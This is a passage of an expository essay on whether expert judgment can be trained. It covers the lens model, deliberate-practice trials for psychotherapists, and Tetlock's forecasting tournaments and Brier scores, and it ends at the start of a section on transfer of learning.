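As in Goldberg's study, all the terms are correlations. G measures knowledge, and is 1 if the person gives the cues the right relative weights. Rₑ measures how predictable the environment is, and Rₛ measures how consistent the person is. C, the leftover correlation, is positive if the person uses a helpful cue that the researchers left out, or combines cues in a helpful way that a weighted sum can't represent.

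If C is zero, a loan officer with knowledge of .9 and consistency of .8, working where predictability is .5, has an accuracy of .9 × .5 × .8 = .36. If training made her perfectly consistent, her accuracy would rise to .45. Perfect knowledge as well would raise it to .50, the most the cues allow. Accuracy alone doesn't show who is more skilled, because a colleague with knowledge of only .7 and consistency of .8 would also score about .50 if he worked where predictability was .9.

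The limit of .50 applies to a weighted sum of the cues that the researchers measured. If the loan officer also noticed a cue they had missed, and C were .2, her original accuracy would be about .46 instead of .36. Rₑ would also rise once the researchers added the new cue to their list. Training can thus raise the measured limit by teaching people to notice more cues, as the neonatal nurses' course tried to do, but only if those cues exist.

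Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled studies of 259 tasks, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. Their averages were:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (rₐ) | .55 |
| Knowledge (G) | .81 |
| Predictability (Rₑ) | .79 |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | .80 |
| Leftover correlation (C) | .05 |

These averages come from a working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from a somewhat larger set of papers and again describes accuracy as fairly high. The .55 figure probably overstates the accuracy of everyday judgment, because more than four-fifths of the tasks in the working paper were laboratory tasks, and most of those had only two or three cues. With more than three cues, average knowledge fell from .88 to .71.

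### What helps people learn in a noisy environment

Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no correlation between the predictability of a task and either people's knowledge (−.01) or their consistency (.08). People used the cues about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones, and were less accurate in noisy ones mainly because the cues were less informative. In studies outside the laboratory, people were more consistent when the environment was more predictable (a correlation of .52), though their knowledge was not clearly better. These findings qualify Kahneman and Klein's first condition, because noise limits accuracy but doesn't necessarily stop people learning how much weight to give each cue. However, the average task was fairly predictable, so the results are weak evidence about environments with almost no regularity.

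The results on feedback fit less well with Kahneman and Klein's claim that people will find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback. In 163 tasks that measured learning, accuracy rose by .18 over about 100 attempts on average. But after allowing for differences in starting level and in the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that it helped to tell people the outcomes or how they had been weighting the cues. Information about the task did help, such as how strongly each cue goes with the outcome.

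A likely reason is that each outcome depends on luck as well as on the cues. Someone who changes her rule after every miss will often be reacting to luck, and her judgments will become less consistent. Earlier researchers had found that outcome feedback helps in simple tasks with two cues but not in complex, uncertain ones. The comparison is mostly between different studies, and a hundred attempts in a laboratory is far less practice than a career provides, so outcome feedback may still work slowly. But the finding favours teaching people what the cues mean over leaving them to work it out from results, which requires a teacher who already knows.

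The lens model also helps identify what needs training. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, nurses judged physically simulated patients less accurately than written cases. They were just as consistent with the simulated patients, but their knowledge score fell because they made poorer use of the signs. Practice on paper might not have revealed this weakness.

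The model's main simplification is to give each person one fixed set of weights. People switch between cues that carry similar information, such as checking a patient's colour when they can't hear her breathing well. Someone who does this sensibly may look inconsistent in the equation. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, a recent refinement, argues that the usual version captures only how accurate people are, and proposes a "diffusion lens model" of the process of adjusting to the cues.

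### Whether the conditions can be checked in advance

Kahneman and Klein admit that it isn't always easy to tell how regular an environment is. Their argument about share prices doesn't depend on anyone's record. For long-term political forecasts, they reason backwards, concluding that the task must be impossible because experts did no better than newspaper readers in a long study. If researchers call an environment regular only after finding good experts in it, the claim that experts do well in regular environments can never turn out false. Shanteau's lists are a weak test of the claim for the same reason, since he looked for the features of fields with good experts after learning which fields those were.

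Reasoning backwards can also go wrong when everyone is skilled. Larrick and Feiler report that American football teams can assess college players well, and the players they rate more highly have better careers. But no team reliably picks better than its rivals, because they have all invested in the same expertise. A researcher who compared only the teams might conclude that choosing players is pure luck.

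A fairer test measures the environment separately from the experts. Researchers can record cues and outcomes and calculate Rₑ before looking at the experts' judgments. A high value shows that there is something to learn. A low value is less conclusive, because the researchers may have recorded the wrong cues. The method also needs many cases with known outcomes, which are hardest to get in the fields where people most disagree about expertise.

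The second condition is easier to check. An employer can count how many judgments of a given kind someone makes in a year, measure how soon the results arrive, and see whether those results include the options the person rejected.

*The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* argues that experts should have the largest advantage over novices on moderately structured problems, because novices can also manage very structured problems and nobody does well on problems with hardly any structure. In a controlled experiment on a moderately ill-structured problem, experts chose fewer but more informative pieces of information than novices did. They were also more confident in their judgments, and this was justified because their judgments were more accurate.

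### Learning from other people's cases

Kahneman and Klein's second condition is about what one person has had a chance to learn, but most people don't learn a job only from their own results. Larrick and Feiler point out that nobody has to find out for themselves which mushrooms are poisonous. A medical student learns from thousands of earlier patients before treating any, and can study rare diseases that she might see once in her career. A profession can therefore train good judgment even if each member's own feedback is poor, as long as someone has collected the results and tested the conclusions drawn from them.

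Without such tests, a profession can pass on its mistakes just as efficiently. For centuries, doctors taught one another to bleed their patients, although bleeding harmed them.

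## Psychotherapists and practice without agreed standards

Psychotherapists have no agreed measure of a good therapist and no teaching method known to produce one, whereas a violin teacher can hear a wrong note and use exercises passed down through generations of teachers. Therapists hardly improve with experience alone. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Development of Highly Effective Psychotherapists* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) cites research suggesting that they overestimate their own effectiveness by about 65% on average. Researchers have nevertheless tried to design deliberate practice for therapists and have tested it in trials.

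### A measure, a set of skills and a coach

To practise deliberately, therapists need some way of scoring what they do. Researchers have mainly used three measures:

- **Patients' symptoms.** Patients fill in a questionnaire about problems such as anxiety before and after therapy.
- **The alliance.** Patients rate how well they and the therapist work together, including whether they agree on the aims of therapy.
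- **Facilitative interpersonal skills.** Therapists watch short films of difficult patients and reply to each one. Raters score the replies for qualities such as warmth, empathy and persuasiveness.

Symptoms matter most, but they take weeks to change. A rater can score a therapist's reply the same day, but the score may have little to do with whether patients get better. Berning, Sell and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* that interpersonal skill scores have predicted later treatment success in several studies. But Fiorentino Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues (2026) note in *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* that it isn't clear whether the scores reflect training in therapy or a more general social ability. The therapeutic alliance correlates with outcomes at only .28, according to a meta-analysis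 that Lagerberg and colleagues cite.

Symptoms also depend on much besides the therapist. In Chow and colleagues' data on 69 British therapists and 4,580 patients, differences between therapists accounted for 5.1% of the variance in outcomes, after adjusting for how unwell the patients were at the start. One standard deviation in therapist skill therefore corresponds to √.051, or about .23, standard deviations in patient outcomes. Even a course that raised an average therapist above 84% of her colleagues would improve her patients' outcomes by only that much. A simple trial would need about 300 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, and somewhat more in practice, because patients who share a therapist tend to have similar results.

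Researchers also had to divide therapy into skills that people can practise separately. A manual by Boswell and Constantino identifies ten such skills for cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps patients change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The skills include agreeing an agenda for the session and responding to a patient who resists treatment. *Integrating Deliberate Practice Into Group Supervision* describes the coach's job as correcting the trainee and adjusting the task as she improves. But there is so little evidence on what makes therapists better that it is hard to know whose corrections to trust.

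### One exercise from start to finish

Lagerberg and colleagues based an online course on this manual. In each session, therapists read a short introduction to one skill, including criteria for a good response, then split into groups of two or three. In a group of three, one person plays the patient, one plays the therapist and one observes.

Suppose they are practising responding to resistance. The patient says gloomily that he agreed to this approach and understands it, but has started to doubt that it suits him. The therapist answers as she would in a real session, and the role-play stops there. If she defended the treatment by citing research, the others might tell her that she hadn't acknowledged his doubt. She then answers the same line again. In the manual's example answer, the therapist says she is glad he mentioned it, puts the agenda aside and asks what has and hasn't felt right.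 The participants couldn't see this answer, because the researchers wanted natural replies.

Between attempts, the therapist rates how hard she found the line. The patient can then play it with more emotion if it was too easy, or with less if it was too hard. The group repeats a line up to six times and then swaps roles.

The exercise has a clear goal, immediate feedback and plenty of repetition, but it lacks the objective standard a violinist has for playing in tune. The therapist learns only that two colleagues preferred her second answer, and a real patient might have wanted to hear about the research.

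### Practice hours and patients' outcomes

With Ericsson's advice, Chow and colleagues developed a questionnaire about how therapists tried to improve, and they invited the 69 therapists to fill it in. Seventeen did, and 15 of them reported their hours of solitary practice. Of these 15, those who practised alone longer had patients with slightly better outcomes (*p* = .037). The seven who ranked in the most effective quarter of the full sample practised alone about 2.8 times as much as the other eight.

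Practice explained only 0.3% of the variance in patients' outcomes, which Lagerberg and colleagues call extremely small. That description is a little unfair, because all the differences between therapists together explained only about 5% of the variance. Practice would therefore account for roughly 6% of the differences between therapists, equivalent to a correlation of about .24 between practice and effectiveness.

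The small number of therapists is a more serious problem. The *p*-value is based on 1,549 degrees of freedom, which assumes about as many independent observations as there were patients. But each therapist had only one figure for practice. With 13 degrees of freedom, which is about right for 15 therapists, the same test statistic gives a *p*-value of about .06. The researchers also tested three other measures of how therapists spent their time, and none predicted outcomes. One was time spent on solitary activities, which we would expect to give a result similar to the one for practice.

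Less effective therapists were also less likely to take part, and the questionnaire asked about current habits, not the practice that had made therapists effective. Lagerberg and colleagues report that Janse and colleagues failed to replicate the finding in 2023.

The therapists' own ratings suggest that little of this practice involved feedback. For relevance to improving, they rated thinking over past sessions at 8.2 out of 10 and thinking about future ones at 8.4, but reviewing recordings of their sessions by themselves at only 4.0. Unlike a recording, a therapist's memory leaves out whatever she failed to notice during the session.

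### Gains on the exercise

Most trials have found that practice improves the skill being practised. *The influence of deliberate practice on skill performance in therapeutic practice* (Nurse, O'Shea and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 studies, including nine papers on seven randomised trials. In all seven trials, people who had practised did better on the main measure than people taught in more traditional ways, such as lectures and group discussions. The papers covered between 36 and 109 participants each, mostly students. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in eight of the nine papers and rated the other as high-risk.

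The gains can last for some time. Westra and colleagues found that both groups' skills had declined several months after a workshop on responding to resistance, but the group that had practised was still ahead.

In *Improving responses to challenging scenarios in therapy*, Chow, Lu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 39 experienced therapists to practice with feedback and 33 to practice without it. According to Simply Psychology's summary of the trial, the therapists had 11.6 years' clinical experience on average and were mostly psychologists from Singapore. They watched eight short films of difficult moments in therapy and wrote down in detail how they would respond to each. Two raters scored every response in the feedback group for interpersonal skills, and the therapists in that group got advice based on their scores. The other group only reflected on how they might have done better.

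Scores rose in the feedback group and did not change in the reflection group. The improvement mostly carried over to new patients and to a new kind of problem, though not to the patient in the final film. Participants' ratings of their own responses were unrelated to their scores, and the reflection group rated themselves higher than the feedback group. But 49% of the feedback group and 33% of the reflection group dropped out. If those who were improving least were the most likely to leave, the measured benefit is larger than the true one.

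A smaller German study, *(Proper) practice helps* (Barke, Doering and colleagues, 2025), also reported gains in a pilot with 17 students who had 11 hours of training in basic skills. Before and after the course, each student talked for five minutes with an actor playing a patient. Raters who didn't know which recordings came first scored the later ones higher by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, depending on the skill. The abstract mentions no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from having met such an actor before.

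These studies show that therapists can learn to give responses that raters score highly. If the scores predict outcomes because such responses help patients, then the training probably helps patients too. But the scores may predict outcomes because perceptive people do well both on the test and with patients, in which case raising a therapist's score may not help. Similarly, a vocabulary test may predict how well children read, but teaching them the words on the test won't do much for their reading.

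### Gains for patients

Lagerberg and colleagues asked patients instead of raters. They recruited 37 Swedish therapists and randomly assigned 18 to the eight-week course described above and 19 to a waiting list. Each weekly session lasted 75 minutes, including 55 minutes of role-play. Patients rated the alliance anonymously before and after the course, on six questions scored from 0 to 5.

The ratings fell by 0.40 standard deviations among patients of the trained therapists and rose by 0.49 among the others. The difference between these changes narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .054). This is weak evidence that the course did harm, because therapists chose which patients to invite and collected ratings for only about 10% of sessions before the course and 6% after it. Ten of the 19 therapists on the waiting list collected no ratings the second time. Still, the trial provides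 no evidence that the course helped.

The manual calls for a trained supervisor to give the feedback, but the Swedish therapists mostly gave it to one another. Chow, in *Can "Deliberate Practice" Make Things Worse?*, concludes that feedback from peers without a coach can confuse people and hinder learning. He may be right, but the trial can't show this because no group had a supervisor in every role-play.

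The recent English study did include supervision. *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice* (Malins, Figueredo and Saxon, 2026) reports on nine National Health Service therapists who did 32 hours of training over ten weeks. The Health Research Authority's *Automated Feedback on Psychological Therapies* describes a weekly mix of individual practice, one-to-one supervision and small-group practice. The researchers compared 97 patients whom the therapists saw in the ten weeks before the training with 79 they saw during it.

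| Measure | Before training | During training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with reliable improvement in anxiety | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| Patients with reliable improvement in depression | 58% | 61% | 3 points |

The therapists' skill scores rose significantly and by a large margin, but the changes in patients' outcomes were not significant. Assuming that all the patients contributed results and were independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −3 to 23 points for anxiety and from about −12 to 18 for depression. There was no comparison group, so even a clear improvement might have had another cause, such as a change in the kind of patients referred. NIHR ARC East Midlands' press release, *Deliberate practice training approach could improve effectiveness of psychological therapy* (2026), reports the increases without saying that they were not significant.

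Malins and colleagues also tried to speed up feedback with a machine-learning tool that predicts from a recorded session whether the patient will improve. According to the press release, it identifies sessions that are going badly with about 90% accuracy. A tool like this could give therapists feedback within days, based on patients' health and not only on raters' opinions. But few patients agreed to let the tool assess their sessions, because they had concerns about AI.

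A Canadian agency had more encouraging results. Over seven years, it combined deliberate practice with regular monitoring of patients' progress, and outcomes improved by 0.035 standard deviations a year, or about 0.25 in total, across more than 5,000 patients. That is a substantial gain, given how little therapists differ in their effects. But the agency had no comparison group, and monitoring might have helped on its own. *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* (James, Saxon and Barkham, 2024) describes a similar effort in an English service and concludes that management changes followed by individual feedback to therapists are a feasible way to improve outcomes. Because the service used both, we can't tell how much the feedback contributed.

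Berning and colleagues designed a German trial to isolate the effect of the teaching method. They planned to assign 240 trainee therapists, who would treat about 1,000 patients, to one of four versions of the same workshops. The versions would use deliberate practice, feedback based on a fixed rating scheme, both, or ordinary teaching. All trainees would get the same theory and number of hours. The researchers would score the trainees' interpersonal skills and ask patients about their symptoms after every session for 24 weeks. With about 250 patients in each group, the trial could still miss a realistic benefit, though repeated measurements should make it more precise.

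### What counts as deliberate practice

These results are hard to combine because researchers disagree about what counts as deliberate practice. *A systematic review of deliberate practice in psychotherapy (2025)* found 20 studies, only three of which met the definition that specialists in the field now use. The review found the evidence on patients' outcomes too preliminary to support or refute the method. Nurse and colleagues also began with strict criteria, but so few studies qualified that they accepted those that "largely" fitted the definition.

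The 2025 review counted three qualifying studies. That same year, Chow, Lu and colleagues described their own trial as the first in psychotherapy training to include every part of deliberate practice. Both claims could be true only if the two groups used different definitions. Researchers could avoid this dispute by reporting what people practised, who corrected them and how often, and by testing whether each part matters.

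### Whether to wait for better standards

Ericsson's approach to expertise starts with people who reliably outperform their colleagues. Researchers work out what these people do differently, and teachers then build training around it. On this view, therapists began designing exercises too early, before anyone had established what the best therapists do.

It is possible to find the best therapists, but it takes many patients. If differences between therapists account for 5.1% of the variance, the reliability of a therapist's average result over *n* patients (the share of the variance in such averages that isn't luck) is

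.051*n* / (1 + .051(*n* − 1)).

| Patients per therapist | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 10 | .35 |
| 40 | .68 |
| 75 | .80 |
| 150 | .89 |

Chow and colleagues gathered data for four years and had a median of 40 patients per therapist, with a minimum of ten, so some of the therapists in their top quarter were probably just lucky. Finding out what the best therapists do differently is even harder. Age, gender, qualifications, years of experience and theoretical approach did not predict outcomes in their study. Interpersonal skill is a more likely explanation, but it is still unclear how much training can change it in ways that patients notice.

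Other researchers would rather begin with rough measures. Lagerberg and colleagues, citing Nurse and her co-authors, warn that overly strict boundaries around deliberate practice may hold back new methods suited to therapy. A good argument for this view is that a randomised trial can show that training works before anyone knows who the best therapists are. A clinic could randomly assign half its therapists to weekly practice, then check whether their patients' symptoms improved more than those of the other therapists' patients.

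People may get better at the wrong thing. For example, raters might reward warm, reassuring replies when a patient with a phobia needs his therapist to push him to face what he fears. A therapist who practises for the raters could then score higher while this patient gets worse.

Ericsson's order of work would reduce this risk, but it could delay training for years, and an exercise copied from the best therapists would still need a trial. It seems more sensible to start with rough measures and regularly check them against patients' symptoms. Therapists can do this because their patients can report within months whether they feel better. People whose only measure is the opinion of other practitioners have no such check, and could practise the wrong thing for years without finding out.

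## Political forecasters and feedback that comes late

Events eventually show whether a political forecast was right, so forecasters can check their forecasts without relying on other people's opinions, but they have rarely done so. Every December *The Economist* forecasts the coming year, and according to Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), its readers then forget what it predicted. The issue for 2011 gave no hint of the revolutions about to spread across the Middle East.

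In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for forecasts precise enough to score. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The Long Now Foundation (2007) puts the total at 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts. The experts included journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, they rated three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. (Some accounts give 82,361 forecasts, apparently because they count each rating separately.)

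In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that simple rules and statistical models were more accurate than the experts, who were more accurate than undergraduates. Tetlock rejects the claim, common in popular accounts, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower finding, that experts struggled to beat both people from other fields and forecasts that simply extended past rates of change, such as how often leaders lose office.

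The better experts differed from the worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called people who explain events with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who hold several ideas more tentatively "foxes". Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the foxes were significantly more accurate. But Tetlock said in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions. People who make bold forecasts will occasionally be right when nobody else is, and their audience may forget the forecasts they got wrong.

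Famous experts also tended to be less accurate, though fame may not be the cause. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that experts who want media attention shouldn't be diffident, so journalists may prefer overconfident experts.

### The Brier score

Tetlock's later work uses the Brier score, which measures the distance between a forecast and what happened. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of someone who says an event is 90% likely, and therefore 10% likely not to happen. The score adds the squared errors for the two outcomes:

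- If the event happens, the score is (.9 − 1)² + (.1 − 0)² = .02.
- If it doesn't, the score is (.9 − 0)² + (.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Someone who always says 50% scores .50.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected score is .7 × .18 + .3 × .98 = .42, where lower is better. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it rises to .50, and if she claims to be certain, it rises to .60.

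An average score over many forecasts can also be broken down to show what kind of mistakes someone makes. It equals the calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has no resolution and scores .42. One who says 60% on half the days and 0% on the rest, and is right about both frequencies, is just as well calibrated but scores .24.

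### An hour of training

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. The teams estimated the probabilities of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before January 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit its success to training, teamwork, prediction markets, selecting top forecasters, and the formulas that combined their forecasts.

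The project ran randomised experiments during the tournament. Some volunteers took a short online course, which lasted about 45 minutes at first and never more than about an hour. The main version taught them to:

- start from a comparison class, meaning a group of similar past events, and ask how often the event happened
- average estimates from sources such as polls, models and expert panels
- use past trends and statistical models, with caution
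- watch for common biases, such as overconfidence.

Later versions added advice on updating forecasts and some political science. The table compares people working alone who took the course with those who got no training.

| Tournament year | Forecasters compared | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement | Chance that a trained forecaster beats an untrained one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
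| 2011–12 | 271 | .42 | .38 | 10% | 63% |
| 2012–13 | 399 | .39 | .34 | 12% | 66% |
| 2013–14 | 213 | .34 | .32 | 6% | 59% |
| 2014–15 | 233 | .38 | .35 | 7% | 58% |

The last column is calculated from the published test statistics and assumes that accuracy is normally distributed. The effect is modest, but large for an hour's work. The corresponding figure for more experienced clinicians was about 53%.

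The figures include only people who attempted more than 30 questions. In the first year, 152 untrained and 119 trained people qualified, although the groups had started at about the same size. If the weaker trainees were more likely to attempt too few questions to qualify, the training would look more effective than it was. But Mellers and colleagues also found a clear effect of training in an analysis that apparently included almost everyone.

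The experiment also lacked a comparison group that spent 45 minutes on something else. In the first year, some volunteers took a different course, on imagining possible futures and questioning assumptions, and those working alone improved by 11%. Any serious course might therefore help, perhaps by making people try harder. However, the two courses overlapped, since both warned about biases, and across all the groups the probability course worked significantly better. Extra effort is also unlikely to explain a gap that lasted all year, especially as the trained volunteers attempted fewer questions.

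Trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament season, eight to ten months after the course. They could reread the course material at any time, and the project revised it each year, so the results don't show how long the benefit of a single session would last without a reminder.

### Teamwork, practice and selection

Working in teams helped more than training did. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to teams of up to 25 people, later 15, who could share news and criticise one another's reasoning online. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions open for at least a month.

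| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | .46 | .39 | .26 |
| Trained individuals | .42 | .36 | .24 |
| Untrained teams | .38 | .32 | .16 |
| Trained teams | .40 | .28 | .16 |
| Superforecasters | .25 | .19 | .07 |

Team members forecast separately, so their advantage didn't come from averaging their answers. But they got extra advice on working together, which may account for some of the advantage.

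The effect of practice is harder to assess. In three of the four years, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. But someone who revises a forecast in the last week also has more news to go on, so the correlation doesn't show that practice improved anyone's skill.

Returning volunteers provide a better test. In the second year, untrained people who had already forecast for a season scored .39, the same as untrained newcomers. The project had moved its best forecasters into separate teams, which makes the remaining veterans look slightly worse, but it moved only five people from each group. People seem to have learned less from months of forecasting, with regular scores and a leaderboard, than from an hour of instruction.

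The superforecasters were the top 2% from the first year, and the researchers put them in five teams of 12. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that they stayed far ahead, with no fall back towards the average two years in a row. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen.

The top forecasters were therefore skilled, but the size of their lead doesn't measure how skilled they were when chosen, because they also worked with other excellent forecasters. They made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. To separate the effect of selection from the effect of elite teams, the researchers would have had to leave some top forecasters in ordinary teams.

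*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) also describes the best forecasters as better at inductive reasoning, more open-minded and better informed about politics. But in the project's analysis of all four years of training trials, ability tests predicted accuracy fairly consistently, while measures of open-mindedness and persistence didn't.

### Why the delay mattered so little

Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so forecasters often waited months to learn whether they had been right. But the course taught rules that other people had already worked out and that apply to almost any uncertain event, so it didn't depend on forecasters learning from results. This fits Karelaia and Hogarth's findings, in which people learned more from information about the task than from outcomes.

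In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the probability that government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Such events had happened in about 20% of four-month periods, so the best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their estimates as time passed. If the daily risk is constant, the estimate with 20 days left should be about 1 − 0.8^(20/122), or 4%. A forecaster can do this calculation without having seen how earlier forecasts turned out.

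On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone (higher scores are worse). Someone who saw only this outcome might conclude that base rates (how often such events usually happen) are misleading. But the researchers could see that the training helped, because they could average scores over 199 questions from the first two years.

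The delayed scores were more useful for testing the course than for teaching the forecasters. Each question had a deadline and a definite answer, and hundreds of people answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare methods within a season. Apart from the delay, this was what Hogarth would call a kind environment.

The trials don't show which rule improved the forecasts. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes for the rules they had used. Forecasts that drew on comparison classes were more accurate, while the political advice had no clear benefit. But questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier to forecast.

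### Less noise or more insight

The researchers designed the course to reduce biases, such as ignoring base rates. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces a statistical model that divides forecasting ability into the three parts named in its title. Its analysis suggests that reducing bias was not the course's main effect.

They illustrate it with two tosses of a fair coin, where the forecaster has to estimate the chance of two heads, which is 25%. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. Someone who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and these forecasts vary because of real information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also switch between 50% and 0%, but this variation is noise.

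Applied to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled, the model attributes these reductions in the Brier score to each part:

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals vs untrained individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained teams vs untrained teams | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Trained teams vs trained individuals | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
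| Superforecasters vs trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

On this analysis, people who trained alone learned nothing new about world politics, but they became more consistent. Mellers and colleagues had found that training improved resolution as well as calibration. Less noise also improves resolution, even without greater insight, because random variation hides what a forecaster knows.

Noise made these volunteers' forecasts less accurate. The researchers estimate that about 19% of the events happened. On their version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1 (lower is better), someone who forecast 19% every time would have scored about .19 × .81 = .15. Untrained individuals scored .21 and trained ones .19. Nobody could have known the 19% in advance, but a rough guess at it would have beaten the average volunteer. Trained teams did slightly better than the constant 19% forecast, at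 .14, and superforecasters did much better, at .08.

Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that their noise term could include systematic errors that the model doesn't represent. This could happen because the main version of the model gives each group a single level of bias. If one person always guesses too high and another too low, their biases largely cancel out in the group average, and the model counts the difference between them as noise. A course that corrected both people would then appear to reduce noise. This problem is less likely to affect the finding that training added no information.

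If training mainly removes noise, an organisation could average several people's forecasts instead. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise. But averaging requires several people to judge the same question, so training may be more useful to someone who has to decide alone.

### What the tournament left out

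The volunteers were not typical of people who make forecasts at work. They all had a degree, 64% had some postgraduate training, and they had completed about two hours of tests to take part. The same team ran all four seasons, and many volunteers returned, so the later results are not independent replications.

Forecasters in the tournament also answered only questions that someone else had chosen. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, though not at forecasting. A Brier score doesn't measure the ability to notice an important question that nobody has asked.

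Finally, the questions were short-range. The longest stayed open for 418 days, and most closed much sooner. Evidence about longer periods is scarce because many old long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score or relied on information that is no longer available, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found when it looked at them.

Tetlock and his co-authors had a few forecasts that were precise enough to score. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and had also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 the outcomes were known. Specialists beat well-informed generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-term advantage. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, calls the specialists'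 success on nuclear weapons the surprise finding.

These results suggest that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but the results are fragile. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues also list small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for people to think as limitations.

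The study didn't test training, but it identified a mistake that a course might correct. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the risk over a century is 1 − .99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. A teacher could explain the right method in a few minutes, but it would help only people whose yearly estimate was about right, and they would get little feedback on that estimate.

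More recently, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run risks from AI. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither changed the other's views much. The superforecasters had earned their title on questions that mostly closed within a year, so their record doesn't show whether the specialists should have deferred to them on questions about the distant future.

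## Chess lessons, brain training and the limits of transfer

The forecasting volunteers took a course on forecasting and got better at it. Parents who pay for chess lessons often hope for far transfer, meaning that a child who learns to think ahead at the board will also think more clearly in maths. If far transfer were common, people whose jobs give poor feedback could train their judgment on a game that gives good feedback.

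### Guessing the areas of paper shapes

*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) reports early experiments on whether improvement in one skill spreads to others. In one, six people guessed the areas of paper rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular shapes without feedback. They then practised on rectangles alone, checking the true area after each of one to two thousand guesses, and repeated the first test.

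By the end of practice, their guesses about the training rectangles were off by about 2 square centimetres on average. On the final test, they were off by about 7 on similar rectangles, half as much as before practice. On other shapes they were off by about 14, compared with 18 before, and two of the six people had become worse. Thorndike and Woodworth found that some of the skill was even narrower, with people judging one area much better than another just one square centimetre larger.

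The results were similar when people practised marking certain kinds of words on a page. After about 250 minutes of marking English verbs, one person was 30% faster and made half as many mistakes. The same person was only 4% faster at marking other parts of speech, and their mistakes rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements". People who practised finding words containing both *e* and *s* improved their accuracy most on words with *s* and *p* or with *e* and *r*, where one of the letters was the same.

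One person in the area experiment did much better than the rest on unpractised shapes, reducing their average error from 28 square centimetres to 5. During practice, this person had noticed that they tended to guess too low and had begun to correct for it. The correction also helped with circles and triangles, so it was an element that all the tasks shared.

Thorndike and Woodworth described their experiments as rough and warned against relying on any one person's results. The area experiment also had no comparison group. In the word experiments, eight people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between and were 5% to 14% faster the second time. Part of the small spread that Thorndike and Woodworth found may therefore have come from repeating the test.

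### What a chess master remembers

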